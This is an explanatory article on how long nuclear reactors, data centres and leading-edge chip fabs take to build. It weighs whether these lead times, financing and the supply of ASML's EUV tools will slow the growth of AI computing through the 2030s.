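# How Long Nuclear Plants and Two-Nanometre Chip Factories Take to Build, and Whether That Limits AI

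## The two supply chains behind AI: electricity and advanced chips

Frontier models are the most capable AI systems of their day, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They run in data centres, which are warehouse-sized buildings full of computers, and they depend on electricity and advanced chips, both of which can take a long time to supply. Building a nuclear reactor is one of the slowest ways to get more electricity, and building a factory for "two-nanometre" chips, the newest generation on the market, is one of the slowest ways to get more chips. People often say each takes about a decade, and some conclude that AI will have to wait for them.

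### From the model back to the power plant

Developers train a model by running a vast number of small calculations that adjust it to fit its data. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts a recent frontier training run at about 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. To finish in months, companies spread the work over hundreds of thousands of accelerators, which are chips designed for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). The trained model then answers users' requests, a process called inference. One answer takes about 10<sup>14</sup> calculations, so a training run takes about as many calculations as a trillion answers.

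Almost all the electricity that goes into a chip turns into heat, so a data centre has to power pumps and cooling plant as well as servers and network equipment. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, multiplies a chip's rated power by 2.5 to get the power that the whole building needs. OpenAI plans a campus at Abilene, Texas, with 400,000 Nvidia chips and 1.2 gigawatts (GW; one gigawatt is a billion watts) of power, according to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from EPRI, a research institute of the electricity industry. That is 3 kilowatts per chip, of which the chip itself uses 1.2 by Epoch's multiplier. A large modern reactor produces about 1.1 GW, so Abilene at full size would use slightly more than the output of one reactor. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* lists 0.3 GW in operation at the site in April 2026.

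A data centre on the grid needs a power plant to generate electricity, high-voltage lines to carry it, and transformers at the site to step the voltage down. Any of these can be missing. New power plants and large users have to wait in the interconnection queue before the grid operator connects them, and a connection may require new lines. Bye writes in *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?*, in the magazine *Asterisk*, that a transmission line typically takes about ten years. That is as long as the usual figure for a reactor. Some developers therefore generate their own power at the data centre (on-site generation), mostly from natural gas.

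### From the model back to the chip-making machine

An accelerator combines several chips. One or more large processors do the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside them supply the data. A separate manufacturing step, advanced packaging, joins the chips closely so that data can pass between them fast enough, and it needs its own factories. The processors are patterned on wafers, thin silicon discs 30 centimetres across, in factories called fabs. Fabs depend on machines that only a handful of companies can supply.

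A shortage anywhere along this chain delays finished accelerators, and in 2026 the fab is not the only bottleneck. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last at least until the end of 2027. So a new processor fab adds accelerators only if memory and packaging grow with it.

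### How much power AI uses

Epoch AI calculated that the chips sold by the five largest manufacturers would need 30 GW worldwide at the end of 2025 if they all ran at full power at once. That is about the peak demand of New York State. Epoch added up the chips' rated power and multiplied the total by 2.5. People often misquote the result, which is the most common figure for AI's present demand, as the power that AI actually draws.

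Measured consumption looks lower. The IEA's estimate for AI-focused data centres in 2025, as Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) reports it, is 155 terawatt-hours (TWh). A plant that delivers one gigawatt all year round produces 8.76 TWh, so 155 TWh corresponds to a steady 18 GW. The gap between 18 and 30 is smaller than it seems. Data centres' power requirements have been doubling roughly every year, by Ostrovsky's account, and a stock of chips that doubles to reach 30 GW in December has averaged only about 22 GW over the year. An actual draw of 18 GW is then some four-fifths of the maximum. (The two estimates do not cover exactly the same machines, so the match should not impress anyone too much.)

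For 2030 the range is wide:

| Forecast for 2030 | What it covers | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Our World in Data, from IEA data | AI-focused data centres, worldwide | 465 TWh a year, or a steady 53 GW |
| EPRI, August 2025 | Capacity of AI data centres, United States | could be more than 50 GW |
| Ostrovsky, July 2026 | Power demand of AI data centres, United States | could reach 100 GW if the trend continues |

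The IEA has since published its *World Energy Outlook 2026*. Data centres of all kinds now have a capacity of 120 GW, and the agency expects them to add another 120 GW by the end of the decade, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. Three-quarters of the addition, or 90 GW, would be for AI, equivalent to about eighty large reactors. Much of this is already under construction. The agency tracks 93 large AI sites by satellite, and Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* reports that their capacity was 17 GW in September 2026 and will be about 50 GW when they are finished.

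The IEA has already lowered its projections to account for shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment. Because they estimate what will get built, they are not evidence that supply will meet everything AI companies would like to buy. A projection that extends the current trend, such as Ostrovsky's 100 GW, comes closer to measuring demand without those limits, but it assumes that money and enthusiasm will keep growing at the same pace.

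Single training runs matter separately, since a developer prefers to have the chips for one run close together, where they can exchange data quickly. EPRI put the largest runs of 2025 at 100 to 150 megawatts (MW, a thousandth of a gigawatt), against 22 MW for GPT-4 in early 2023, and projected more than 4 GW by 2030. The reasoning behind such a projection fits in one line:

$$P = \frac{C}{E \times T}$$

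Here *P* is the power, *C* the number of calculations in the run, *E* the number the hardware performs per unit of energy, and *T* the length of the run. EPRI found that *C* has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. It assumes that each year *E* will improve by 33 to 52 per cent and *T* will lengthen by 10 to 20 per cent. Even with better chips and longer runs, power would therefore grow between 2.3-fold and 2.9-fold a year if *C* keeps its pace. Developers can also split a run between sites so that no single site has to supply all the power, and EPRI notes that companies have already synchronised data centres 15 to 50 miles apart.

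### What a reactor does

In a reactor, neutrons split uranium atoms. Each split releases heat and more neutrons, which split further atoms, and operators keep this chain reaction steady with materials that absorb neutrons. In the usual design, water carries the heat away and becomes steam, which turns a turbine that drives a generator. Coal-fired plants use steam to generate electricity in much the same way.

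A nuclear plant differs from other power plants because its fuel keeps giving off heat after the chain reaction has stopped. Immediately after shutdown, this residual heat is around 6 per cent of the reactor's full thermal power, or about 200 MW in a plant that generates 1.1 GW of electricity, and the cooling system must remove it. This is why nuclear plants have back-up cooling systems, a heavy containment building and a regulator who inspects the welds. A gas-fired plant needs none of this, and builders can finish one much sooner.

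Nuclear power is attractive for data centres because a reactor can supply steady electricity day and night for well over a year before it stops for new fuel. A small modular reactor (SMR) would do the same on a smaller scale, producing up to about 300 MW from a unit made in a factory and assembled on site. It would take several SMRs to match the output of one large reactor.

### What a fab does, and what "two-nanometre" means

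A fab builds chips on a wafer layer by layer. Machines deposit a thin film, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical, project a pattern onto it, etch away the unwanted material and clean the surface, then repeat the cycle. The most advanced chips take more than a thousand steps over several months. A speck of dust or a slight tremor can ruin the pattern, so the machines stand in a cleanroom, a hall with filtered air and a floor that damps vibration.

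The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). Air and glass lenses absorb this light, so EUV machines work in a vacuum and steer it with mirrors. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes these machines.

"Two-nanometre" is the name of a generation of chip manufacturing process, or node. No part of the chip has to measure two nanometres, and neighbouring transistors sit tens of nanometres apart. Node names once matched a real dimension of the transistor, but they stopped doing so decades ago, and manufacturers now use a smaller number to mean "the next generation". The two-nanometre generation does change the transistor's design. The gate, which switches the transistor on and off, now surrounds the channel through which current flows, whereas in earlier designs it covered only three sides. Less current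 leaks, so the chip does more work for the same electricity. A better node therefore slightly reduces the demand for power plants.

AI makes little use of two-nanometre chips so far. The Nvidia chips intended for Abilene are made with an older, four-nanometre-class process. New two-nanometre fabs therefore matter for the accelerators of the next few years, and older production lines would keep running if those fabs were delayed.

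Timing also depends on yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. If a wafer has room for 60 large processors, the fab gets 24 working ones at a yield of 40 per cent and 48 at 80 per cent, from the same machines and silicon. Much of the output a new fab adds in its early life comes from raising its yield.

### The stages of a long project

Reactors and fabs have little in common as machines, but their projects pass through similar stages.

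| Stage | Reactor | Fab |
|---|---|---|
| Site and permits | Survey of ground, water and grid; safety and environmental review; construction permit | Search for land, power, water and skilled staff; environmental permits; often negotiations over subsidies |
| Construction | First concrete, containment, reactor vessel, turbine hall | Ground-breaking, building shell, cleanroom, supplies of gas and purified water |
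| Testing | Trials without fuel, loading of fuel, first chain reaction, first connection to the grid | Installation and adjustment of machines, trial wafers |
| Ramp | Power rises in steps to full output | More machines and wafers, higher yield, volume production |

In the United States, an owner who builds a reactor under a construction permit from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also needs an operating licence before running it. Owners can overlap the stages of a project by ordering the reactor vessel before the permit arrives, or by reserving EUV tools before construction of the fab begins. This saves years if all goes well, but if the permit is refused, the owner is left with very expensive equipment and no permission to build.

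Reactors and fabs differ most in how they ramp up output. A reactor that has passed its tests goes from nothing to its full 1.1 GW fairly quickly. A fab may sell its first chips when only part of the cleanroom holds machines, so "the fab has opened" can mean almost any level of output. Volume production, when the fab makes chips for sale in quantity, is a more useful milestone than opening.

### Five years or twelve

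Take an invented reactor with the following history.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | A company decides to build and starts looking for a site |
| 2 | It applies for a construction permit |
| 5 | The regulator grants the permit |
| 6 | Workers pour the first concrete |
| 11 | The plant delivers its first electricity to the grid |
| 12 | It reaches full commercial output |

How long a plant takes to build depends on which start and end points are used. For the same plant, the construction time, from first concrete to first grid connection, is five years. The time from permit application to full output is ten years, and the lead time, from the decision to build to useful output, is twelve.

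The choice between lead time and construction time also affects what one can learn from the figure. If the regulator had spent one year on the permit instead of three, the lead time would have fallen to ten years while the construction time stayed at five. Anyone who looked only at construction times would have concluded that faster licensing achieved nothing. For a fab, construction time runs from ground-breaking to first production, so it excludes site selection and most of the ramp-up in output.

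### "About a decade"

Bye writes that traditional nuclear plants take more than a decade to build. Her example is the newest American reactor, Unit 4 at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which began construction in 2013 and came online in 2024. Those eleven years exclude planning and licensing. But one reactor, in a country that had almost stopped building them, is weak evidence for a general rule. People also cite a decade for advanced fabs, but that figure depends heavily on whether they count from ground-breaking, the choice of a site, or the first research on the node.

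People who agree on how long reactors and chip factories take to build still disagree about whether that will limit AI. Some, including Bye, think electricity will run short before chips do. She argued that chip production would become the tighter limit only if it came in at the very bottom of the forecasts. Accounts of the *World Energy Outlook 2026* differ on this. Tom's Hardware put the power grid above chips as "the real bottleneck", while Asianet Newsable reported shortages of memory and chip packaging alongside the delays in grid connections. Others doubt that a reactor's lead time matters much when a data centre can get gas turbines, or solar panels and batteries, sooner. Ostrovsky expects that the United States will probably generate enough electricity, because energy costs little compared with the chips it powers.

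The causes of delay are in dispute too. Two researchers whom Bye interviewed blamed permits for the slow growth of American power supply. If they are right, and the same holds for reactors and fabs, governments could shorten the wait by changing the rules. New rules would help much less if the time goes into engineering, or into relearning how to build a plant that nobody in the country has built for a generation. A company that orders a reactor in 2026 also has to guess how much computing the world will want in the late 2030s. Bye acknowledges that the AI boom may have collapsed by then.

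## The argument that long building times will slow AI

The amount of computing that AI developers want has been multiplying every year, and larger orders take longer to fill. In 2025 Epoch AI argued that this combination will soon slow the growth of AI, even though investors could in theory pay for far more computing than they do now. The argument depends only on investors' caution and these longer lead times, not on reactors or other projects that take a decade to build.

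### Why investors go in steps

Even a developer convinced that more compute (computing power and the chips that supply it) makes better AI would find it hard to fund a thousandfold increase all at once. The second phase of Colossus, the data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, needed nearly $10 billion of hardware. A thousand times as much would cost at least $10 trillion, and nobody knows what it would earn. In an economic model called GATE, the best amount to invest in AI today is $25 trillion, but Epoch AI calls that result dubious. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tried to raise $7 trillion in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief.

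Epoch AI expects investors to buy perhaps ten times more hardware, rather than a thousand times more at once, and see what the resulting AI earns before deciding on the next tenfold increase. A mistaken tenfold purchase would cost a hundredth as much as a mistaken thousandfold one. This approach takes time, because investors learn nothing about the returns until someone has built the hardware and released a model that runs on it. Epoch AI therefore counts lead time from the planning of a new model to its release. For a fab, it counts from when investors can credibly promise the money to somewhere between the first chips and full output, which it admits is vague.

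### How lead times grow with the order

| What the developer needs | Its investment in compute | Lead time | Epoch AI's evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented GPUs | Under $30 million | About 0 | Google Cloud asks for three days' notice at most |
| Its own GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months | Meta waited 6 months for 10,000 Nvidia chips |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years | Typical for sites with 100,000 GPUs or more |
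| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years | About 2 years at Abilene, 4–5 at Meta's Hyperion site |
| More machines in an existing fab | $30 billion | 2 years | 12–18 months for delivery, then installation and ramp-up |
| A new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years | About 3 years of construction in Arizona, plus permits and preparation |

The dollar figures are what one developer invests in compute, not the price of the building. Epoch AI thinks a developer's orders would outgrow the existing fabs once its investment reached $300 billion. In 2024, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's processors, produced one to two million H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time. An investment of $300 billion might require tens or hundreds of millions of GPUs.

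Epoch AI sums up the table as one extra year of lead time for every tenfold increase in compute. That is about right on average, since lead time rises from zero to four and a half years over the four tenfold increases between $30 million and $300 billion. But each tenfold increase up to $30 billion adds between eight months and a year, while the last one, which requires a new fab, adds about two years.

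The entry for power plants is optimistic. American plants of 100 to 1,000 MW have historically taken two to six years to build, and Epoch AI chose the low end because it expects demand from AI to clear some of the obstacles. A new American reactor could not be built in two or three years, because the latest one spent eleven under construction. The analysis therefore assumes that the extra electricity comes from other sources, and it still predicts a slowdown.

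### From 2030 to 2035

Epoch AI put OpenAI's compute in 2025 at just over $15 billion, growing 2.2-fold a year. (The growth rate comes from the company's spending on compute, which rose from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to about $13 billion in mid-2025.) A trillion dollars is 67 times as much, and at 2.2-fold a year that takes

$$n = \frac{\log 67}{\log 2.2} \approx 5.3 \text{ years}$$

So without any delay, OpenAI would reach a trillion dollars of compute in late 2030. Epoch AI's corrected date is around 2035, but it is not obvious how one extra year per tenfold increase produces that date. A 67-fold increase is only 1.8 tenfold increases, so adding a year for each would move the date to 2032.

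The delays have to pile up, and Epoch AI does write that they "accumulate". It states the rule only in words, but a simple reconstruction comes close to its date. Growth of 2.2-fold is about a third of a tenfold, so each such step lengthens the next one by about a third of a year, or four months. Suppose the first step takes a year, as it does now, and investors start each step only when they have seen the results of the one before. Then *n* steps take

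$$T = n + 0.34 \times \frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

years, which for 5.3 steps is 9.2.

| OpenAI's compute | Without longer lead times | With delays that pile up |
|---|---|---|
| $15 billion | mid-2025 | mid-2025 |
| $33 billion | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| $73 billion | mid-2027 | late 2027 |
| $160 billion | mid-2028 | mid-2029 |
| $351 billion | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| $773 billion | mid-2030 | late 2033 |
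| $1 trillion | late 2030 | late 2034 |

The result is sensitive to the extra year. Near the end of its analysis, Epoch AI gives a figure of eight months per tenfold increase and says it might be only four. The trillion would be reached in mid-2033 if the figure is eight months, and in early 2032 if it is four.

The forecast for 2035 is even more sensitive to the assumption that investors wait for one order to pay off before placing the next. A long lead time does not in itself slow growth. If everyone ordered fabs five years before needing them, new fabs would open on schedule each year, and compute would grow as fast as if they took a week to build. Growth slows only if investors wait, so the forecast depends mostly on how they behave.

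### Ordering for demand that has not arrived

Why not order early, then? At 2.2-fold a year, a plant ordered today opens into a market about 11 times larger if it takes three years to build, 52 times larger if it takes five, and 2,700 times larger if it takes ten. The last figure would turn OpenAI's $15 billion into $40 trillion, about a third of what the world economy produces in a year. Nobody will order on that basis, because everyone can see that the trend must bend before then. The difficulty is that nobody knows when. Suppose an industry builds for growth of 2.2-fold a year and gets 1.5-fold, which would still be a spectacular boom:

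| Lead time | Growth in demand at 2.2-fold a year | Growth in demand at 1.5-fold a year | Capacity built for each unit needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 11 times | 3.4 times | 3 |
| 5 years | 52 times | 7.6 times | 7 |
| 10 years | 2,700 times | 58 times | 46 |

The buyer of a single reactor avoids most of this risk, because one reactor can supply one large data centre whatever the rest of the market does. The risk falls on whoever has to predict how many reactors, turbines or fabs the whole industry will want.

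Even a modest forecasting error can leave companies short of capacity. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* (Patel and Dean, 2025) puts the time needed to build a data centre of a gigawatt or more at about two years, so companies must plan their 2030 capacity in 2028. If they plan for spending to grow 30 per cent a year and then want 40, they will be 20 GW short in 2030. Suppliers further up the chain are even more cautious about expanding. A factory for turbines or transformers earns its money back only if demand lasts 10 to 30 years, and gas turbine makers remember nearly going bankrupt in the early 2000s, after they expanded for a boom in electricity demand that then collapsed.

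Yet the same lead times put developers that wait for certainty at a disadvantage. A developer that wants chips in 2031 from a fab that takes five years to build has to help get it ordered in 2026. If it waits until demand is certain, bolder rivals will have reserved the output. In December 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the developer of Claude, complained that some rivals were "YOLO-ing", or betting recklessly. Kim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, thought that Anthropic would probably suffer for having underestimated demand. The company soon agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, and part of its successor, from xAI for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That was more than Anthropic had spent on compute in all of 2025.

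Anthropic has since made commitments on a very different scale. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that the company's filing lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, with about half due before the end of 2030. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that many of its customers can leave with little or no notice. Anthropic therefore still carries most of the risk of committing early.

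### Ways around the wait

Anthropic's borrowing is the best evidence against the idea that investors wait for returns. When it announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt that investors then provided, much of it before the company's revenue rose sharply. For the largest loan, $34.5 billion for Google's AI chips, the lenders committed the whole sum at the start. They pay it out in about 16 stages, which depend on deliveries of the hardware that serves as collateral rather than on returns.

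The lenders did want protection. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover part of any loss on $30 billion of the loan, and Google gave similar backing to the data centres. Lenders asked for 8.5 per cent interest on the part without Broadcom's support and 5.75 per cent on most of the rest, though some of that gap reflects who gets repaid first. Epoch AI concluded that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute, which is hard to reconcile with its forecast from the year before.

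Builders can also open a large data centre or fab in phases, but not a large reactor. The first hall of a data centre can earn money while workers build the rest, and Epoch AI already allowed for this when it placed very large data centres near the low end of its range.

xAI finished the first phase of Colossus, with more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, in 122 days, when one to two years would have been normal. This shows that the usual lead time for a data centre includes a lot of slack. It is weaker evidence that slower projects, such as leading-edge fabs, can be sped up, because xAI used chips from existing fabs and nobody has built a new one that quickly.

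Paying more can shorten building times to some extent, and AI companies can afford to do so. Patel and Dean estimate that chips make up 60 to 70 per cent of a data centre's cost and lose their value in about three years, so every month spent waiting for a building or a power supply is expensive. Power generation is only about 7 per cent of the cost. The three largest makers of gas turbines expect to sell about 100 GW of turbines for $100 billion over five years. If buyers paid double, the extra $100 billion would cover 20 years of those makers' investment at its present rate, and power would still be only about 14 per cent of the cost of the data centres. That might persuade even a manufacturer wary from past experience to expand. But it is easier to add factories with more money than to add trained electricians, who Patel and Dean think may be the scarcest input of all.

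AI might eventually shorten construction by improving designs or controlling robots on building sites, though Epoch AI calls this very speculative. Any help would also come after the next few rounds of orders, because developers would first need the compute to build such systems.

### The forecast against the record

So far the largest developers have grown faster than Epoch AI assumed. Its starting figures, $13 billion of spending growing 2.2-fold a year, imply that OpenAI would be spending at a rate of about $29 billion a year by mid-2026. OpenAI expects to spend about $50 billion in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year, with nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The electrical capacity of OpenAI's data centres grew from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW at the end of 2024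 and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025.

This is evidence against the 2.2, but weaker evidence about the delays. On the reconstructed schedule above, the delayed path does not fall a full year behind until 2029, so fast growth in 2026 does not rule out slow growth in 2031. The two companies have also grown partly by taking a larger share of what the industry builds. At the end of 2025 they together used only 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute, and a developer can avoid a long lead time by renting capacity that someone else ordered years ago.

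The industry as a whole cannot do that, so its growth is a better test. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause between two generations of Nvidia chips. Individual sites show no sign of slowing. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3-fold a year. If bigger projects are taking longer, companies have so far started them early enough that the delay does not show in this record.

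Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft invested over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Microsoft cut its spending plan for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, not because it had lost confidence. Investors seemed less confident. Meta's shares fell nearly 7 per cent the day after it raised its spending plans, and one strategist in *Big Tech earnings to test AI boom amid market turmoil* (The Korea Times, 2026) thought the appetite for such spending was "slowing rapidly".

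But the returns are arriving quickly. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue tripled in a year to an annual rate of more than $40 billion. Investors who insist on seeing results do not have to wait long if the capacity of each batch of chips sells out as soon as it is running. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the company bought its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and still could not meet demand.

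Growth will be harder to sustain once the leading developers can no longer take a larger share of the world's compute. If two companies hold 20 per cent of it and quadruple their compute every year while the total triples, they will hold about 80 per cent within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as the industry does. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold annual growth would then require investment in AI to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks this is feasible only if AI has begun to speed up the whole economy. Orders of that size would also require new fabs, which take four to five years to build, EUV tools to equip them, and connections to a congested grid. Epoch AI's forecast may be right about the mechanism but too early in its date.

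### What slower compute growth would do to AI

A developer short of compute runs fewer or smaller experiments, and so finds fewer improvements to its algorithms. The shortage would affect the largest training runs later. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that these runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another one to two years if developers gave them a larger share of their compute. Developers have already used some of that room. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic devotes at least 66 per cent of its compute to training, research and internal use. An even larger training run would have to displace either paying customers or experiments.

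Better algorithms could make up for part of the loss. In 2024 IFP, a think tank in Washington, estimated that training compute was growing about fivefold a year and that algorithms were improving about threefold a year, meaning that a given level of ability needed a third as much compute each year. Multiplied together, these gave about a fifteenfold improvement a year, or a thousandfold improvement in two and a half years. If compute growth halved to 2.5-fold and algorithms kept their pace, the same thousandfold improvement would take 3.4 years. It would take 4.3 years if the shortage of experiments also cut the gain from algorithms to twofold. With no growth in compute, threefold gains from algorithms would take a little over six years to produce the same improvement, though they probably would not continue at that rate.

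On these numbers, slower building would delay AI progress but not end it. Epoch AI likewise sees no reason to expect a "wall", because developers could keep training new models with a fixed amount of compute, and chips would keep improving. In an older study, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also expected progress to continue, but thought that better hardware and algorithms were unlikely to make up fully for slower growth in compute.

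*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, disputes the pessimistic half of this argument. It considers AI systems that take over AI research and improve their own algorithms, with each generation speeding up the next, without additional hardware. The usual objection is that research requires experiments, which need compute. Forethought thinks there is a good chance that this would not hold the process back, although it presents the paper as a rough note in which it has limited confidence. If it is right, the lead times of fabs and power plants will matter much less once AI can do the research, but developers still need hardware to reach that point.

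## The argument that chip-making machines will set the limit

Epoch AI's slowdown depends on investors who wait for returns before they order more. Another argument works even if investors never hesitate: whatever they pay, the world will be unable to make enough of the machines that print advanced chips. The most detailed version comes from Dylan Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, an interview of March 2026. He runs SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chip factories and data centres. (The Patel of Patel and Dean is his interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel.)

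Patel argues that the scarcest item in the supply chain keeps changing. A few years ago it was advanced packaging, and in 2025 it was electric power. Companies got past both because packaging lines, power plants and data centres are fairly simple to build. Amazon has finished a data centre in eight months, whereas a fab takes two to three years. Patel thinks American data centres can find the power they need. He expects the tightest limit on chips to be cleanroom space in 2026 and 2027, and the EUV tools that ASML makes for those cleanrooms by 2028 or 2029.

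### Three and a half machines per gigawatt

Patel starts from one gigawatt of Rubin, the chip generation Nvidia introduced in 2026. Each gigawatt takes about 55,000 three-nanometre wafers, 6,000 five-nanometre wafers and 170,000 memory wafers. A three-nanometre wafer has about 70 patterned layers. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines can print most of them, but the finest 20 need EUV. If one "pass" means exposing a whole wafer once in an EUV tool, the three-nanometre wafers alone need about 1.1 million passes (55,000 × 20).

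The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million. (That leaves 900,000 passes for 176,000 wafers, or about five each.) He reckons that a tool exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 per cent of the time, which makes about 590,000 passes a year. One gigawatt therefore occupies

$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000}{75 \times 8{,}760 \times 0.9} \approx 3.4$$

tools for a year, which he rounds up to three and a half.

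In early 2026 the industry had 250 to 300 EUV tools. Patel expected ASML to add about 70 in 2026 and 80 in 2027, and to reach 100 a year by 2030, which would bring the total to about 700. At 3.5 tools per gigawatt, that would be enough to make 200 GW of new AI chips a year, if all of them were used for AI chips.

The 200 GW covers only the computers. Cooling and electrical losses add 20 to 30 per cent, so the data centres would need 240 to 260 GW of new supply every year. The IEA expects data centres of all kinds to add 120 GW over the rest of this decade. At Patel's upper limit, the industry would add that much in about six months.

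It is a limit only compared with what the largest buyers want. Sam Altman wants OpenAI to add a gigawatt a week by 2030, or 52 GW a year. Patel thinks Anthropic and Google will each need about as much, and Elon Musk wants to put 100 GW a year into orbit. Together they would need about 256 GW a year, not counting chips for phones, PCs or other AI companies.

### Testing the inputs

ASML has raised its planned output since March. In July ASML (2026) put its capacity for standard EUV tools at around 65 in 2026, planned to add 30 per cent for 2027, and was looking into another 30 per cent for 2028. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) puts this at roughly 85 tools in 2027 and 110 in 2028, compared with 44 shipped in 2025. ASML would then pass 100 a year two years earlier than Patel expected.

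The effect on the total is modest, because tools accumulate slowly. If ASML stays at 110 tools a year after 2028, the industry will have 730 to 780 at the end of 2030 instead of 700. But most of the tools delivered in 2030 will print few chips before 2031, because ASML has to take each one apart, fly it to the customer, reassemble it and test it again, which takes many months.

Machine speed is the least certain input. Patel uses 75 wafers an hour, but ASML rates its current model at 230 and the successor due in early 2027 at 260, according to Tom's Hardware. At 230 an hour, the 700 tools in his estimate would support more than 600 GW a year. Real output is lower than the rating because some layers need a longer exposure and some machines in use are older and slower.

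A rough check favours the slower figure. At three and a half tools per gigawatt, the machines of early 2026 could make chips for 71 to 86 GW a year. Patel put actual additions at 20 to 30 GW, so AI would be using roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the world's EUV capacity. At the rated speed, the share would be about a tenth. That looks too low, because the blog post *Which AI Bottleneck Matters Most Right Now?* forecasts that AI will take 20 per cent of all memory wafers in 2026, and Nvidia has become TSMC's largest customer.

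Still, the average tool should get faster, and he left such gains out to keep the calculation simple. ASML's finance chief told investors in July that 30 per cent more tools in 2027 would mean about 45 per cent more wafer capacity, because the new ones are better models (Statementdog, *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, 2026). Chip makers can also buy upgrades for machines they already own. ASML has demonstrated a 1,000-watt light source, which should allow about 330 wafers an hour by 2031 (MarketBeat, *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026).

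The number of EUV passes per wafer is likely to rise, at least for memory, because newer generations of memory chip use EUV for layers that manufacturers previously printed with several DUV exposures. With more passes per wafer, the same tools can make chips for fewer gigawatts of computing.

ASML also sells a more advanced version, called High-NA, which collects light over a wider angle and prints finer detail, so one pass can replace several in a standard tool. Samsung and TSMC committed to it in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026). But Samsung plans to use it in volume from 2028, starting with memory, and TSMC only in 2030 or 2031, so High-NA will add little to total capacity before the decade ends.

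The table changes one input at a time, then several together. The 100 wafers an hour, the seven passes and the half share are illustrations rather than forecasts.

| Change to Patel's inputs | AI chips in 2030, GW a year |
|---|---|
| None (he rounds the result to 200) | 207 |
| Only the 600 tools delivered before 2030 | 177 |
| 755 tools, the middle of the range on ASML's newer plans | 223 |
| 100 wafers an hour | 276 |
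| 230 wafers an hour, the rated speed of the current model | 635 |
| Seven EUV passes per memory wafer instead of five | 177 |
| Half of all EUV capacity for AI | 103 |
| 755 tools, 100 wafers an hour, seven passes, half for AI | 127 |

The number of AI chips that can be made depends as much on AI's share of chip-making capacity as on anything ASML does. Faster machines and a larger stock of them raise total capacity, but phones, PCs, cars and ordinary servers will keep using part of it.

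Gigawatts are also an awkward unit for measuring a limit on chip supply. AI chips draw about one watt per square millimetre of silicon, and Patel says better cooling could let them run at two. Chips from the same number of wafers would then use twice as much power but might do only 20 per cent more computing.

### How much growth the ceiling allows

If the chips added each year rise from 20 or 30 GW in 2026 to 200 GW in 2030, they grow 1.6- to 1.8-fold a year. EPRI assumes that computing per gigawatt also rises by 33 to 52 per cent a year as chips improve. Together these allow the computing power added each year to grow 2.1- to 2.7-fold, compared with about 2.5-fold recently, according to Epoch AI. So even if Patel is right about the machines, the industry could keep roughly its present pace until 2030, provided that all of them could be used for AI.

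With half the machines, growth would slow, though not dramatically, to between 1.8- and 2.3-fold. Faster tools could offset much of that slowdown.

The limit tightens after 2030. If ASML delivers 110 tools a year to an industry that has 750, capacity grows by about 15 per cent a year, plus any gain from faster tools. AI could no longer make up the difference by taking a larger share of that capacity. To keep additions growing even 1.6-fold a year, ASML would have to deliver several hundred tools a year and start preparing well before then.

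### Why ASML cannot simply double its output

The machines in short supply account for little of the cost of AI computing. Patel puts the cost of a gigawatt at about $50 billion, and the three and a half machines needed to make its chips at about $1.2 billion. His price of $300 million to $400 million per machine may be a little high, since the 17 that ASML sold in the third quarter brought in about $270 million each. Even at his price, buyers could pay double for the machines and add only about 2% to the total.

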